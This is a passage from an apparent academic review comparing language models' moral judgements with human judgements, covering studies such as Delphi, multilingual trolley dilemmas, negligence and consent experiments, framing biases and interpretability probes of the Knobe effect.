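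These models capture patterns such as the preference for the young, which Martin had criticised Mikhail's model for not explaining, and people can still read their rules. But they lack the distinction that matters most to Mikhail, between killing as a means and killing as a side effect. In these dilemmas, no one's body is used to stop the car, so every death is a side effect. Even from 15 million such decisions, a program can't learn why people object to Footbridge. Visitors to the website also chose which group the car should spare, and didn't judge whether either choice was permissible.

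### Giving the description to a language model

The earlier programs needed a person to prepare each case as logical statements, a causal diagram or a list of characters. Language models can now do much of this work. In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) had GPT-4 read a story and answer factual questions about it, then passed the answers to a model whose workings people can read.

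They used 148 stories about people who break a rule by jumping a queue, damaging a neighbour's property or cannonballing into a pool. In the property stories, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's house. GPT-4 estimated the cost of repairs, and a formula compared this with the money offered. The table shows how often each method agreed with the majority and the average gap between its prediction and the proportion of people who accepted the act.

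| Who described the case | How the method reached a prediction | Agreement with majority | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Existing psychological models | 88.1% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 | Existing psychological models | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | Weights fitted to human judgements | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, which also chose the features | Weights fitted to human judgements | 83.3% | 0.10 |
| Nobody | GPT-4 judged the story directly | 84.3% | 0.29 |

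The hybrids agreed with the majority no more often than GPT-4 did alone, but they were much better at predicting how divided people would be. This is partly because the researchers had fitted the readable models, but not GPT-4, to human judgements. The hybrids also let a researcher see whether a bad prediction came from the description or from the rule.

Some of the errors arose because GPT-4's descriptions were too accurate. People often overestimated the cost of repairs, while GPT-4 came close to the true figure, so the formula predicted the judgements of people who knew the real cost. To match ordinary people's judgements, a program has to represent a case as they do, including their mistakes about the facts.

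In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) learned more of the structure from data. They collected judgements from 101 people on 300 short scenarios about killing, lying, stealing and illegal protest. Each participant judged 50 scenarios and could blame the act, support it or remain neutral. The program grouped scenarios that drew similar answers. A language model then suggested features shared by the scenarios in each group, and the program learned how much each feature counted. In scenarios about euthanasia, for example, the patient's explicit consent made support more likely.

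This method predicted the majority's answer about 60% of the time, while the same language models got about 30% when they judged the scenarios directly. Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, so the models' direct judgements are a weak baseline. The models were fairly small, and two had only seven or eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Morlat and colleagues add that the program needs survey data and works best when the scenarios have similar sentence structures.

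One of their examples shows how easily a description can go wrong. The scenario reads, "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." Its list of features includes "armed attacker", although only the farmer has a weapon. If the label refers to the stranger, it turns a doubtful shooting into self-defence. The program still correctly predicted that most people would support the farmer. People may have imagined an armed stranger too, or the program may have been right by luck.

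A more recent proposal has the language model make subtler assessments. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, starts from the psychologist Kurt Gray's theory that people understand every wrong as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. A language model would identify the agent, the victim and the harm, then rate the agent's intentionality (A), the victim's vulnerability (P) and how far the act caused the harm (H). The wrongness of the act is:

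W = k(A × P × H)^α

Here k depends on the kind of act and is higher for breaking a sacred taboo, while α depends on how sensitive a community is to wrongdoing. Before calculating W, the program would adjust the ratings to match known habits of human judgement. For example, people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is bad, so the program would raise A when a side effect is harmful.

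Suppose k and α are both 1, and a language model rates P at 0.8 and H at 0.9 in both trolley cases. If it rates A at 0.3 in Bystander and 0.9 in Footbridge, W is 0.22 for pulling the lever and 0.65 for the push. The formula correctly ranks the push as worse, but only because the language model had already rated it as more intentional. The formula doesn't explain that rating, and it has no separate term for the five people saved. Multiplication also makes W zero whenever one factor is zero, so a shot that misses a sleeping man would not be wrong unless the language model counted the danger as harm.

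Varshney presents the algebra as a specification for future programs and doesn't test it against people's judgements. A test would need to show that language models can rate intentionality without first judging how wrong the act is. Otherwise, the formula would only restate a moral judgement the model had already made.

The benchmark *CORDA* (2026) leaves even the application of the rules to a language model. One of its prompts describes Footbridge and ranks a ban on direct physical harm to humans above a rule to minimise the number of people harmed. The language model must choose an act and justify it, and a refusal counts as doing nothing. The rules are still in plain English, and a programmer can read them and the model's answer, but not the steps in between. Nobody has defined "direct", so the language model has to decide whether pulling a lever in Bystander is direct harm.

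## How closely language models' moral verdicts match people's

A hand-built program needs a person or another program to turn each story into facts, features or ratings before it can apply its rules. A language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text, can take a case in plain English and give a verdict without that help. Most tests of these models check only whether their verdicts agree with people's, so they test for weak equivalence.

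### What counts as a match

Researchers can compare models with people on the typical answer, the amount of disagreement, or how answers change from case to case. The choice of measure matters for Hauser's loop cases. There, 72% of participants permitted Oscar's act, where the man's death is a side effect, and 56% permitted Ned's, where the man's body slows the train.

A program that permitted both acts would agree with the majority each time but miss the difference that the cases were written to test. A program that used Mikhail's rules would capture that difference by permitting Oscar's act and forbidding Ned's, but it would disagree with the majority about Ned and turn a gap of 16 percentage points into opposite verdicts. Neither program would reproduce the disagreement among people. A program that permitted each act 64% of the time would come close to matching that disagreement and the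 overall average, but it would treat the two cases alike.

Correlations can be misleading too. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between a language model's moral ratings and people's (cited in Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person*, 2025). A correlation stays the same if the model rates every act two points more harshly than people do. It will also be high for any list of acts that runs from murder to helping a friend, even if the model does badly on the close cases.

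### Delphi

Delphi was an early attempt to train a language model to predict moral judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, used 1.7 million examples of judgements about everyday situations, such as ignoring a friend's phone call. Many of the situations came from an advice column, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums, one of which is for people asking whether they behaved badly. Paid online workers, mostly educated white Americans, supplied the judgements. There were far fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements, because the researchers created extra examples by rewording statements as questions and reversing some of them.

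Delphi's developers modelled the project on Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements and look for the patterns behind them. They describe experiments by Mikhail and Hauser as small-scale versions of the same idea. But Rawls wanted principles that a person could state, while whatever Delphi learned is spread across 11 billion parameters.

Delphi's best-known result is an accuracy of 92.8%, but the figure depends heavily on what counts as correct.

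| What counted as a match | Delphi | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the same label out of good, discretionary and bad | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| The same, with good and discretionary merged | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Correctly agreeing or disagreeing with a moral statement | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Human evaluators finding the written answer plausible | 92.8% | Not measured |

The 92.8% comes from evaluators who saw Delphi's answer and judged whether it was plausible. This is an easier test than predicting a person's answer, because someone may find both "it's good" and "it's okay" plausible. The second row is probably the most useful for Mikhail's purposes, since it comes closest to separating forbidden acts from permissible ones.

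*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 79.5% without any training examples. Delphi had an advantage on this test because it had learned from the datasets that supplied the questions. The researchers also wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple acts, such as killing a bear, killing a bear to save a child, and killing a bear to please a child. Delphi's accuracy on these was 88.7%. When a detail changed, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction as people's, but it matched the size of the change only 74.5% of the time.

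A model can match people's verdicts on average in ordinary situations and still make gross mistakes about unusual ones. Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but $15 billion as wasteful. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to the public website found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal answers, and the site added a disclaimer within days. In the researchers' own tests, Delphi failed to affirm a basic human right for some group in 1.3% of about 8,000 statements, and it did worst on poor and homeless people. The failure rate fell to 0.2% when the wording changed from people "have" a right to people "should have" it, so Delphi may have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of how the world is.

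Delphi was also weak on other cultures. It called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people consider it unclean. It also had trouble with risk. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Delphi's creators as saying that it struggled with unlawful acts, and that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

The researchers tried two remedies. Training Delphi on people's judgements about questions it had got wrong reduced the human rights failures from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid that breaks a case into parts, collects Delphi's judgement of each part, adds rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the most consistent overall verdict. In their example, the hybrid rejects mass genocide for the greater good, even though Delphi approves of achieving a greater good.

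### Whom to spare, in 107 languages

Delphi's training data contained few real dilemmas, and one of its sources was designed to exclude divisive subjects such as mercy killing. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on self-driving car dilemmas from the Moral Machine website. The researchers wrote 460 versions of the dilemmas and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. The models included GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini and several versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral, all of which now have successors.

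For each model, the researchers calculated how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over those of low status. They compared these six proportions with people's. If d₁ to d₆ are the differences, the misalignment score is:

misalignment = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅² + d₆²)

The score runs from 0 to about 2.45. A model that differed from people by about 24 percentage points on every measure would score 0.6, and only Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B scored below that. Jin and colleagues conclude that most of the models did not align well with human preferences. GPT-4o Mini did worst, largely because it tended to make the same choice every time. For example, it always spared humans over pets, while some people spared the pets.

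This score mixes errors about which option most people favour with errors about how many people favour it. Suppose that 70% of people favour the same option on all six measures. A model that always chose that option would agree with the majority every time and score 0.73. A model that chose at random would score 0.49, which looks like better alignment. The researchers set each model to give only its most likely answer to each dilemma, so a model that slightly favoured humans in every dilemma would score the same as one that strongly favoured them. This setting may explain some of GPT-4o Mini's extreme results.

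Models' agreement with people varied between languages but was generally no higher in widely spoken ones. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English, 0.68 in Spanish and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Wording also affected the answers. When the researchers paraphrased the dilemmas in five ways for two of the Llama models, at least four of the five answers matched in 76% of cases.

### Larger models and the human average

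Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that better models matched people less closely on 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour. Scott Clifford and colleagues had published these descriptions in 2015, with ratings from a representative sample of Americans. The descriptions are based on Haidt's moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For instance, a student who copies a classmate's answers violates fairness, and an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty.

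Kirgis asked 21 models to rate how wrong each act was, from 0 to 4. The models included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 3. They roughly reproduced people's ranking of the six kinds of violation. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train models to value.

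Almost every developer's larger, more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller ones. The study was small and had only one human sample, which predated the models by about ten years. Some of the gap could reflect changes in Americans' opinions, although that would not explain why smaller models were closer. If the trend is real, a programmer who wants to imitate ordinary people can't rely on more capable models to do it better.

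### Means and side effects

The car dilemmas vary who dies, and the 116 descriptions vary which kind of rule someone breaks, so neither tests the distinction between means and side effects. In 2024 Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues tested it with new dilemmas they generated with the help of a language model. They compared the answers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 with people's. People and models both rated a harm as less permissible and more intentional when it was a necessary means than when it was a side effect.

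This is better evidence than agreement on the famous cases, because the models could not have read these dilemmas before. But both models are old, and there is less evidence about newer ones. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, permitted pulling the lever in Bystander. Most people permit it too, but a program that only counted lives would give the same answer. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) used a wide range of trolley cases, some with five lobsters or a best friend on the track, but changing the victims tells us little about whether models distinguish harm used as a means from harm as a side effect. A stronger test would give current models many matched pairs like the loop cases and compare the size of the difference in their verdicts with the size of the difference in people's.

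### Negligence, consent and hidden fees

The evidence on risk is more recent. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, reran three published experiments with GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Max and Mistral Medium. The models made nearly 10,000 simulated decisions, about half of them while playing a person with a particular age, income, religion and political outlook. In the negligence experiment, each answer came from a new session, so a model could not adjust it to fit an earlier answer.

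That experiment was Jaeger's 2021 study of custom and cost, and it used seven of the models. The table shows how many points each change added to the average negligence rating on a 21-point scale.

| Who judged | Precaution common instead of rare | Precaution worth its cost instead of too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Models playing people | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Models without a role | 8.5 | 6.8 |

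Custom affected the verdicts of both people and models more than cost did. Among models playing people, only Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the reverse. For models in that role, the effect of custom was nearly twice as large as it was for people, and the effect of cost was four times as large. The effect of custom was 4.5 times that of cost for people, 2.2 times for models playing people, and 1.3 times for models without a role. Mistral Medium came closest to people, with effects of 7.4 for custom and 1.7 for cost.

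The human figure for cost is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 2.6. Arbel suggests that people may care about cost more than this one experiment could detect. Cost usually mattered in Jaeger's later experiments, which fits this suggestion, though the participants were told nothing about custom. The models' average of 4.4 is still well above the interval.

The second experiment came from the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers. A customer wants to earn reward points and doesn't care what he buys. In one version, the clerk lies about what the product is. In the other, the clerk lies about whether it earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought he had consented more in that version. The models' pooled answers showed the same odd pattern, and each of the two judgments appeared in seven of the eight models.

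The models rated consent much lower than people did, though. After the lie about points, people leaned towards saying that the customer had consented to the purchase, with an average rating of 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the models on average denied it, with a rating of 2.4. Changing which lie the clerk told shifted both averages in the same direction, but by 0.35 points for the models, compared with 1.04 for people. A disagreement about whether someone consented could change a verdict in Mikhail's model, where consent can decide whether contact is a battery.

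In the third experiment, a contract hid a $2.99 fee in the small print after a salesperson had promised there would be none. All eight models predicted that a court would enforce the fee, gave lower ratings to whether the consumer had agreed to it, and gave the lowest ratings to its fairness. Ordinary people and people with legal training both gave the same order, so we can't tell from the order which group the models resemble. Five models' ratings were closer to ordinary people's and three were closer to those of the legally trained, but with so few models that split could easily be chance.

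### Reasonable quantities

Arbel's first two experiments mainly tested whether a change in the story moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) examined the answers themselves, including how much they varied. The study asked 25 questions, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take. About half of the 500 human participants gave the amount they thought legally reasonable, and the others gave the amount they thought ideal. The researchers compared the reasonable amounts with the answers of 26 models, each asked every question 20 times. The models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Grok families and dated from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones.

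Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly tracked human judgements. The models' answers usually fell within the range of people's, but the two distributions differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, and some medians were far apart.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
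| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

The models' median for immigrant detention was nine times as long as people's, so it is hard to accept the researchers' claim that no median or mean was wildly different. If we treat the medians as limits, a 30-day detention would be unreasonable by people's standard but reasonable by the models'.

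The answers in the table favour the government or companies, which the researchers see as a possible bias. But they did not choose the questions to test for it, and some of the other questions about companies gave no clear result.

On 20 questions, the amount of variation in the answers differed significantly between models and people. The models' answers were usually more alike than people's, even though they came from 26 different models. For instance, when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, almost all of them answered 24 hours. The models' answers varied more on a few questions, such as the one on immigrant detention, where a typical model's answer was 60 days from the models' median and a typical person's was 8 days from the people's median.

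Overall, the models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over, and people with a university degree. The largest gap was between graduates, at 0.706 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, and people with less education, at 0.687. These gaps were statistically significant, but the researchers calculated significance from thousands of simulated sets of answers, so the test doesn't show how well the result would hold up with new participants. The human groups differed significantly from each other on only three of the 25 questions.

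### Answers the models may have read

A model may match people because its training data included the test or a report of the results, a problem researchers call contamination. This matters for Mikhail's question, which requires verdicts on new cases, because a program that only repeats published findings is close to a stored list of answers.

Arbel argues that a model repeating legal textbooks would have put cost above custom, since that is what the textbooks teach. This is a good argument against one kind of contamination, but Jaeger's article came out in 2021 and Sommers's in 2020, so the models could have been trained on evidence that people put custom above cost. Separate sessions don't solve this, because a model that had learned from Jaeger's article that custom matters could still respond to the 90% figure in the story it was given.

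New test items help only partly. Jin and colleagues generated their own dilemmas and translations, so the exact texts were not online. But the main Moral Machine results, including the general preference for sparing the young, had been public since 2018.

In the study of reasonable quantities, the models may have been recalling legal rules. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that the answers to their questions were in the training data. But federal law generally gives the US government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, and California and several other states normally require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The models tended to give exactly these answers. If they were recalling the law, their answer on detention is weak evidence of a bias towards the government, though it still doesn't match ordinary people's.

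Contamination doesn't explain all of Kirgis's results. The 116 descriptions and people's average ratings had been public for years when Kirgis tested the models. Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, so memorised ratings should have brought their answers closer to people's, but their answers were further away than those of smaller models. The best protection against contamination is to write new cases and test models that finished training before anyone published the human answers.

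### How far Mikhail's question has been answered

For simple acts of harm, the answer to Mikhail's question is now largely yes in practice. A program can read an ordinary description of such an act, including one its makers never thought of, and usually give the verdict most Americans would. Delphi could do this for everyday situations in 2021, though it made some serious mistakes, and later general-purpose models can do much of it without special training.

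In harder cases, models' verdicts match people's only partly. GPT-4 and Claude 2 distinguished harm as a means from harm as a side effect in the same direction as people, but they may not have given the distinction the same weight. On negligence, most models correctly identified custom as more important than cost, but exaggerated how much both matter. Such a model might correctly predict which of two careless drivers people will blame more, but it would poorly predict how many people will call either of them negligent.

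People disagree with one another, so a fair standard would be that a model's answers differ from one group's no more than the answers of a second, similar group do on the same questions. The gaps on immigrant detention and consent after a lie look too large to meet that standard. Newer models may do better, but developers train them to give answers the developers consider good, which may differ from most people's.

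## Whether language models reach their verdicts as people do

A language model that matches people's verdicts might work out who did what to whom and apply something like a rule, or it might reproduce what people tend to write about similar-sounding stories. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these possibilities, so a test of strong equivalence needs evidence about how the model gets from the story to its verdict.

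### Right answers and right reasons

In 2026 *Nature* published a roadmap by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities for testing moral competence in language models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, the roadmap's main distinction is between moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. Competence in Chomsky's sense is different, because the underlying rules don't have to be good.

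The roadmap therefore sets a different standard from Mikhail's. A model that judged negligence purely by cost and benefit might have good reasons for its answers, but not the reasons that influenced Jaeger's participants. Strong equivalence requires the model to respond to whatever people respond to, including things they should ignore.

The roadmap's proposed tests are useful for either purpose. Researchers would write questions that models can't have seen, ask them in several formats, and vary both details that matter and details that don't. For example, lying to a spouse is more acceptable when it protects a surprise party, but no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. One proposed question involves artificial insemination that makes a father his own child's half-brother. A model that relied on resemblance might condemn this as incest, although no relatives had sex.

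Few studies have tested for reasons in this way. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that evaluations gave too much weight to accurate verdicts compared with reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that models generally did better than non-experts on standard scenarios, but several did worse than people on new scenarios that hid the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. A trolley story has few irrelevant details, so a model can do well on it without being able to pick out the morally relevant features itself.

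### Dilemmas that differ in one feature

If a model's verdict changes when only one feature of a story changes, the model must be responding to that feature or to the words that describe it. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, found a way to produce many stories that differ in only one feature. They had GPT-4 fill in a template with an agent, an action, a good effect, a harm and other possible causes of the harm, then combined these parts into eight versions of each story. In each version, the harm was either a means or a side effect, either avoidable or bound to happen anyway, and the result of either an action or an omission.

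In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, which would deprive residents of it for a while. In the unavoidable version, the city has ordered construction there anyway. In the omission version, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor doesn't prevent it.

The researchers produced 50 stories and asked 100 people to rate versions of ten of them. The table shows how far each change moved people's average ratings.

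| Change to the story | How permissible the act was | How far the agent intended the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means instead of a side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| Harm avoidable instead of unavoidable | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Action instead of omission | +0.08 | No clear effect |

GPT-4 and Claude 2 responded to both avoidability and means in the same direction as people, and neither model showed a clear effect of omission. The researchers had expected people to judge actions more harshly than omissions, but they didn't. The researchers suggest this is because Noor's omission involves another person's plan, whereas someone who leaves a lever alone only lets events take their course.

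The design is a weak test of Mikhail's theory in one respect, because the stories state their causal structure outright. One sentence in Noor's story begins "As a means to improve some of the park's facilities". Readers of Footbridge have to work out for themselves that the man's body is the means, and Mikhail proposed the conversion rules for this step. A model could pass by responding to the phrase "as a means to".

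Another result suggests that the models reached their verdicts by different steps from people. People's judgements of intention and permissibility were closely related, as they should be if the verdict depends on what the agent intended. The relationship was weaker in both models, perhaps partly because they often declined to answer the question about intention or gave the lowest possible rating.

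GPT-4 also had trouble keeping means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions of a story together, so the researchers had it write them separately. This doesn't prove that its verdicts ignored the distinction, since most of Cushman's participants couldn't explain their judgements about means and side effects either.

### Adding context

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed the circumstances around an act instead of its causal structure. Each of their 302 dilemmas offers a choice between keeping a moral rule and breaking it. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that took them. They then made the benefit of breaking the rule explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the agent's family.

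Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more likely to favour breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. A model that strongly favoured keeping the rule in the original dilemmas moved about as far as one that favoured neither option.

People's answers shifted in the same direction as the models', but for partly different reasons. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, willingness to break the rule rose by 12 points when the victims were family, 11 when the story described the victims' suffering, and 8 when it spelled out the benefit. For most models, spelling out the benefit had the largest effect. If people and models used the same steps, the same additions should have the largest effect on both.

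The researchers also found that a model could agree with people about the original dilemmas without changing its answers as they did when context was added. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people most often, at 65%. An older model, OpenHermes, agreed only 35% of the time, about what guessing among the three answer categories would achieve, yet its shifts followed people's more closely for two of the three kinds of context. However, with 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from chance. Most of the correlations reported for the best-matching models are smaller, so the survey can't rank models reliably.

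### Combining two acts

If a model has something like a grammar, it should judge a complex case by combining its judgements of the parts in a regular way. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this idea on ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models repeatedly chose the morally better of two people, who at first had each done one thing. These choices gave each of 229 acts an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. The models then compared people who had each done two things.

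Adding the ratings of the two acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of the people. Some of the remaining variation was systematic. All ten models rated someone who had done something heroic and something slightly wrong higher than someone who had done two small kindnesses, even though the acts' ratings added up to almost the same total on average. The researchers classed running into a burning building to save a stranger as heroic, punching a friend in an argument as slightly wrong, and returning a lost wallet as a small kindness. The average gap was 35 points, which on the usual Elo scale means the first kind of person would win about 55% of comparisons.

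Twenty-five people also judged five of these comparisons. Their choices matched the models' 62% of the time, and a majority agreed with the models in every comparison. The researchers emphasise that people were divided while the models were unanimous. But they compared individual human choices with ratings that summarised many choices by each model, which would hide some of the models' inconsistency.

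These results show that the models' judgements have a regular structure, though not one of simple addition. They provide little evidence about Mikhail's act trees, which show the parts of a single act, because the models were judging people who had each performed two unrelated acts.

### Biases that people may not share

Systematic errors can also reveal how someone reaches an answer. Two pupils who get the same sum wrong in the same way have probably used the same method. People's moral judgements show framing effects, so a model that worked as people do should show similar ones.

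In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that language models had a stronger omission bias than people, favouring doing nothing more often. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Such a model might say no to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", so its advice would depend on how the user worded the question.

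A study that uses only one wording can confuse omission bias, a preference for inaction, with a bias towards answering "no". Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time, both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to refrain from reporting them. It favours reporting 20% of the time on the first question, which looks like a strong omission bias, but 80% of the time on the second. The average is 50%, so the model has no preference for inaction. *OMIT the Action* (2026) proposes a measure of omission bias that doesn't depend on framing. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) divides the bias towards "no" further, since a model might favour the word itself or the position of an answer in a list.

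Models' moral answers also shift under social pressure. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any argument. On factual questions, the models gave up 40% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. On moral questions, they gave up 37% of each. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad.

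That conclusion is doubtful because, before any pressure, the models chose the approved moral answer from two options only 50.3% of the time. If a model's first answers are no better than guesses, there is no reason to expect it to stick to the right ones more firmly than the wrong ones. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, surprisingly low given that GPT-4 had scored 79.5% on Delphi's test, so the questions or their format may have been at fault.

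### Emotional wording

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added an emotion to descriptions of everyday conduct. "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy…" or "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy…". Seven models rated each version's acceptability from 1 to 7.

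In another set of stories, the researchers compared reasonable claims with unreasonable ones. For example, a speaker might expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their anniversary (reasonable) or because the speaker cheated on him (unreasonable). For five of the seven models, the last column of the table shows how often an added emotion made the model rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones.

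| Who judged | Change after a positive emotion | Change after a negative emotion | Order reversed by a positive or negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% or 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% or 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% or 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% or 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% or 3% |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | Not tested |

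The figure of 20% comes from one small model, and more capable models changed much less. Saim and Jiang say that people don't show the models' systematic shifts, but four people are too few to establish this. The four people also rated all three versions of each story, which may have encouraged consistency, while the models rated each version separately.

The emotions in these stories belong to the person who acts, so they may be relevant to the verdict. Remorse made the models more lenient on average, although it is a negative emotion. People often forgive someone who is sorry, so this leniency is a poor example of an irrational bias. The experiment also doesn't test whether a judge needs feelings, because it changes only what the judge reads.

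### What fine-tuning adds

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show which stage produced a human-like judgement.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) examines the Knobe effect in language models. The effect is people's tendency to call a side effect intentional if it is bad. In Knobe's 2003 experiment, a company chairman starts a programme for profit and doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, most people said the chairman did so intentionally, but few said this when it helped.

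The researchers gave models 80 stories of this kind and asked them to rate how intentional the side effect was from 0 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for bad side effects than for good ones.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Smallest effect after replacing one layer's activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
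| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 | Not reported |

In an earlier study, 22 people who judged some of the same stories showed a difference of 3.15.

These models presumably learned from text that reflects the Knobe effect, so it is odd that they barely showed it before fine-tuning. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict text learns which words occur together but is not pushed to judge consistently, and that fine-tuning then amplifies a tendency that was already there. A simpler possibility is that a model trained only to continue text is bad at answering questions. Its middling ratings might then be a failure of performance, in Chomsky's sense, and reveal little about what it had learned.

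The last column comes from an intervention. A network processes a story in layers, each working on the output of the one before. The researchers ran a story through both versions of a model, replaced the activity at one layer of the fine-tuned version with the activity from the original, and let the remaining layers continue. They tried each layer in turn, and the Knobe effect almost disappeared when they replaced the activity at the most effective one.

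They conclude that the bias sits in a small set of layers, but the method can't locate it so precisely. Replacing the activity at layer 15 also discards everything fine-tuning changed in the first 14 layers, so the procedure may have restored much of the original model. On a test of truthfulness, Mistral scored 43% before fine-tuning, 56% after it, and 46% after the replacement.

### Activity inside one small model

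Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded which of the model's artificial neurons were most active as it read 54 moral questions. An automated system had already described what each neuron responds to. About 5% of the most active neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked of these typically ranked third overall in trolley cases and ninth in other dilemmas and role-playing scenarios. Some of the other leading neurons had descriptions that matched the setting, such as the mechanism for diverting the trolley.

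The researchers suggest that a story's vocabulary may determine which features dominate the model's processing, which would make its verdicts depend on incidental wording. They present this as a hypothesis because they only observed the model's activity without changing it. Greene's brain scans had the same limitation. A neuron labelled "ethics" might not affect the answer, and neurons without that label might jointly represent who harmed whom.

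Dasdan and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, which is far weaker than current models. A study of one model can show that something is possible or refute a claim about all models, but it can't show what is typical. They also kept only one response to each question, so they can't tell a stable verdict from a chance one. Of the 31 answers to trolley cases, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended not intervening, and 11 gave no definite recommendation.

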